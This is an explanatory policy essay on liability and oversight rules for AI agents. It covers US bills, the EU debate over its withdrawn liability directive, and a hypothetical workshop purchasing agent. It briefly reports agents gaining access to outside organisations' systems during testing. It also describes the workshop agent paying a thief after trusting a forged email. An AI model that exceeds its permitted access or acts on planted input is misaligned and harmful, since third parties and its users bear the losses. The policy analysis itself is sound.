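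The Chinese-language report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes separate liability tests for operators and developers under the bill, which it calls the AI Agent Accountability Act. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions when it knew or should have known that its agent could hack.

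Hawley summed up his position as "if you break it, you pay for it". On this account, the bill is less strict, since a developer that took reasonable precautions would not have to pay.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged senators to consider strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. He said that criminal laws against hacking often require proof of intent, a standard written for human defendants. He thought existing rules on negligence, product liability and unfair business practices might already apply, but he expected confusing court decisions and preferred a clear new law.

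Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China. Joni Ernst of Iowa said that China wouldn't pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China, which tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. President Trump had urged Congress to hold back on regulation. On September 29 the White House announced that AI executives had signed a commitment to certain safety values, which Trump called "morally binding".

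The argument about China is stronger against a pause than against liability, because under liability a developer that causes no damage can keep working. Liability would still slow development somewhat, since companies would spend time and money on precautions and insurance, and they would spend more if the law was unclear about which precautions were reasonable.

OpenAI said it was working with Congress on legislation to raise safety standards. It called a lawsuit from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology "completely without merit". The group wants a court order to stop OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not seeking compensation.

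Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would instead attach duties to operation. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that it would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. A developer could not fulfil these duties for weights that other people had already downloaded.

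The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the CLAIM Act, a House proposal, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

### Europe's withdrawn directive

By mid-October, the European Commission was looking into reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had gained access to outside organisations during testing (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Several members of the European Parliament argued that these incidents had exposed a gap in the law.

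They wanted to revive the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. The directive would have made negligence claims easier to prove by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output.

Parliament debated the matter on October 22. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covered testing and development, and compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

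Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook and warned that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese ones. Jozef Síkela, representing the Commission, said that the Commission had supported the directive but that national governments were reluctant and no agreement was likely soon. He pointed to the AI Act and the new product liability rules (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

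Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, objected that fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating its victims. The critics have the better argument about harm during testing, because the new product liability rules apply only after release and do not entitle companies to compensation. The rules would therefore not help a company whose systems an unreleased agent had damaged.

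But the 2022 proposal would fill only part of this gap, because victims would still need to show that somebody was at fault. If a developer took reasonable care to contain its test and the agents still escaped, the victim would have no claim under the proposal. Van Sparrentak's comparison with a phone charger suggests that the developer should pay even then.

### What regulators need to keep knowing

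Liability compensates for harm after it happens, but a regulator hoping to prevent the next incident needs to know what agents are doing now. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the documents companies file under the AI Act before a sale can soon be out of date.

The information authorities receive later is patchy. Providers of high-risk systems must investigate serious incidents but aren't specifically required to report what they find. Providers must also specify ways for people to oversee a system, but the Act doesn't clearly oblige the deployer, who is closest to the agent's work, to use them. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models and fine them. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir that the Commission sent its first requests about three weeks later.

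California will receive regular summaries from large developers, but it exempts the summaries from public records law. From 2027 the public will get a yearly report on critical incidents that combines the details and removes the names. At the Senate hearing, Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried that many incidents would never be reported.

Officials also need the expertise to understand what they receive. Gardhouse and colleagues put salaries for senior technical staff at the AI Office at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles at METR. Illinois partly addresses this problem by making developers pay for outside experts. But few people have the necessary skills, and auditors who hope to be rehired the next year have a reason to be lenient.

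### The workshop's third week

Suppose the joinery workshop loses money twice in its agent's third week. On day 9 the agent noted that 10 mm dowels don't fit the workshop's drilling guides, which take 8 mm. On day 17 it misreads the note and orders $380 of 10 mm dowels, which the merchant cuts to length and won't take back. On day 19 it pays $420 to the thief, using the bank details it copied from the forged email on day 4. The office manager finds both mistakes on day 21.

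If all three kinds of duty applied to purchasing agents, they would have worked as follows:

| Trigger | Who must act, and when | What the duty would require | Effect on the $800 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | The provider, before day 1 | Tests with forged emails and old notes, and a warning that the agent may treat emails as fact | Could have prevented the theft, but not reliably the dowel order |
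| Operation | The workshop and the provider, from day 1 | Checks of notes and orders, full records, a response to fraud, and a way to suspend payments | Could have prevented the theft at a check on day 7 or 14, and the dowel order if someone saw it before the merchant cut the wood |
| Developer | The company that trained the model, if it is large enough, before and after the agent's month of work | A safety framework, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits | Probably none |

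A release test can easily include a forged email followed by an invoice, because many customers will face that fraud. No tester could have known about the note on dowels, though a broad test of how the agent reads its own notes might have exposed the weakness.

The operational duties are most useful after day 21. The manager would have to suspend the agent's payments and tell the bank and the provider about the theft. The provider could then search its records for the thief's account number and warn any of its 10,000 customers whose agents had saved it. Without a duty to report, the provider might never hear about the theft, and the thief could keep using the same email.

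The developer's duties hardly matter here. An $800 loss is far too small to count as a catastrophe, so nobody would have to report it under SB 53. If the agent's provider is a small firm that rents its model from the developer, the firm would have no duties under any of the three state laws.

Even if everyone had complied, the workshop could still have lost $800, because these duties specify precautions and not who pays when they fail. A broken duty might help the workshop recover the $420, for example if the provider had received reports of the same fraud on day 10 and ignored them. The loss on the dowels would be harder to recover, because the merchant supplied what the agent ordered, careful human buyers also misread notes, and the loss is purely financial. Unless the provider's contract promises a refund, the workshop will probably bear that loss.

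### Duties that follow an agent's features

Instead of choosing one trigger, legislators could assign duties according to what an agent can do and who controls it. A rule of this kind might look at four features:

| Feature | Duty | Who would have it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent state | Record where each note came from, and include old notes in tests | Whoever runs the harness |
| Power to act | Limit the agent's permissions and log its actions | The deployer, using controls that the provider must supply |
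| Irreversible effects | Require approval or a delay first | Whoever designs the harness |
| Continuing provider control | Watch for faults across customers, fix them and warn people | The provider |

These duties would have worked well in the workshop's month. The harness would have held the payment to the new account until the manager had phoned the supplier. It might also have asked her before ordering non-returnable goods, if the order page made that clear.

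The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill that Mark Warner of Virginia introduced on July 21, 2026, would let consumers authorise agents to act for them on large online platforms. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, an agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission. The agent would have to follow the user's instructions, keep records that others can audit in real time, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person.

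But the bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. It is also aimed at consumers, so the workshop would probably gain nothing from it.

Sorting agents by their features has its own drawbacks, including uncertainty about how to classify them. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts tried to place 106 uses of AI in the AI Act's risk categories and could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them. Features can be just as unclear. Someone can cancel an order within an hour but not after the merchant has cut the wood, so the same order can be reversible at first and irreversible later. A customer could also take on new duties without noticing, just by changing a setting.

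SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to apply a useful test to such definitions: whether a company can know in advance that a definition covers it, whether outsiders can verify this, and how simple the definition is. Persistent state and the power to act do fairly well on this test, because an inspector can look at the agent's files and permissions. Irreversibility does badly, so legislators could replace it with a short list, such as payments to new accounts, deletions without a backup and signed contracts. A small firm could follow the list, although it would not cover the dowels.

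Compliance could also cost more than the harm it prevents. If the office manager spent 15 minutes a week checking the agent's notes, at $40 an hour, her time would cost $520 a year. In the earlier example, forged emails cost the average workshop only $21 a year. Even if her checks prevented all of that loss and one $380 mistake every year, they would save only $401. A $5 change to the provider's software would be far better value, so most of the duties should fall on the provider where it keeps control.

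A workshop that runs downloaded weights has no provider to make that change, so it would have to do the work itself or switch to a hosted agent. A rule meant to protect small businesses could therefore push them toward a few large companies.

Legislators would also give up a simple rule that is hard to evade. A company can't easily hide $500 million in revenue, but it can redesign a product to avoid a feature. It could replace the purchasing agent with the four services described earlier and say that its product has no persistent state. A workable law would have to treat the services and their shared supplier file as one system.

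Certification could restore some of the lost simplicity. Under the AI AGENT Act, a provider approved by a recognised body would be presumed to have complied, although others could still challenge that presumption. This would suit the parts of an agent that stay the same between inspections, such as a rule in the harness that holds payments to new accounts, but it could not cover notes the agent writes after an inspection.
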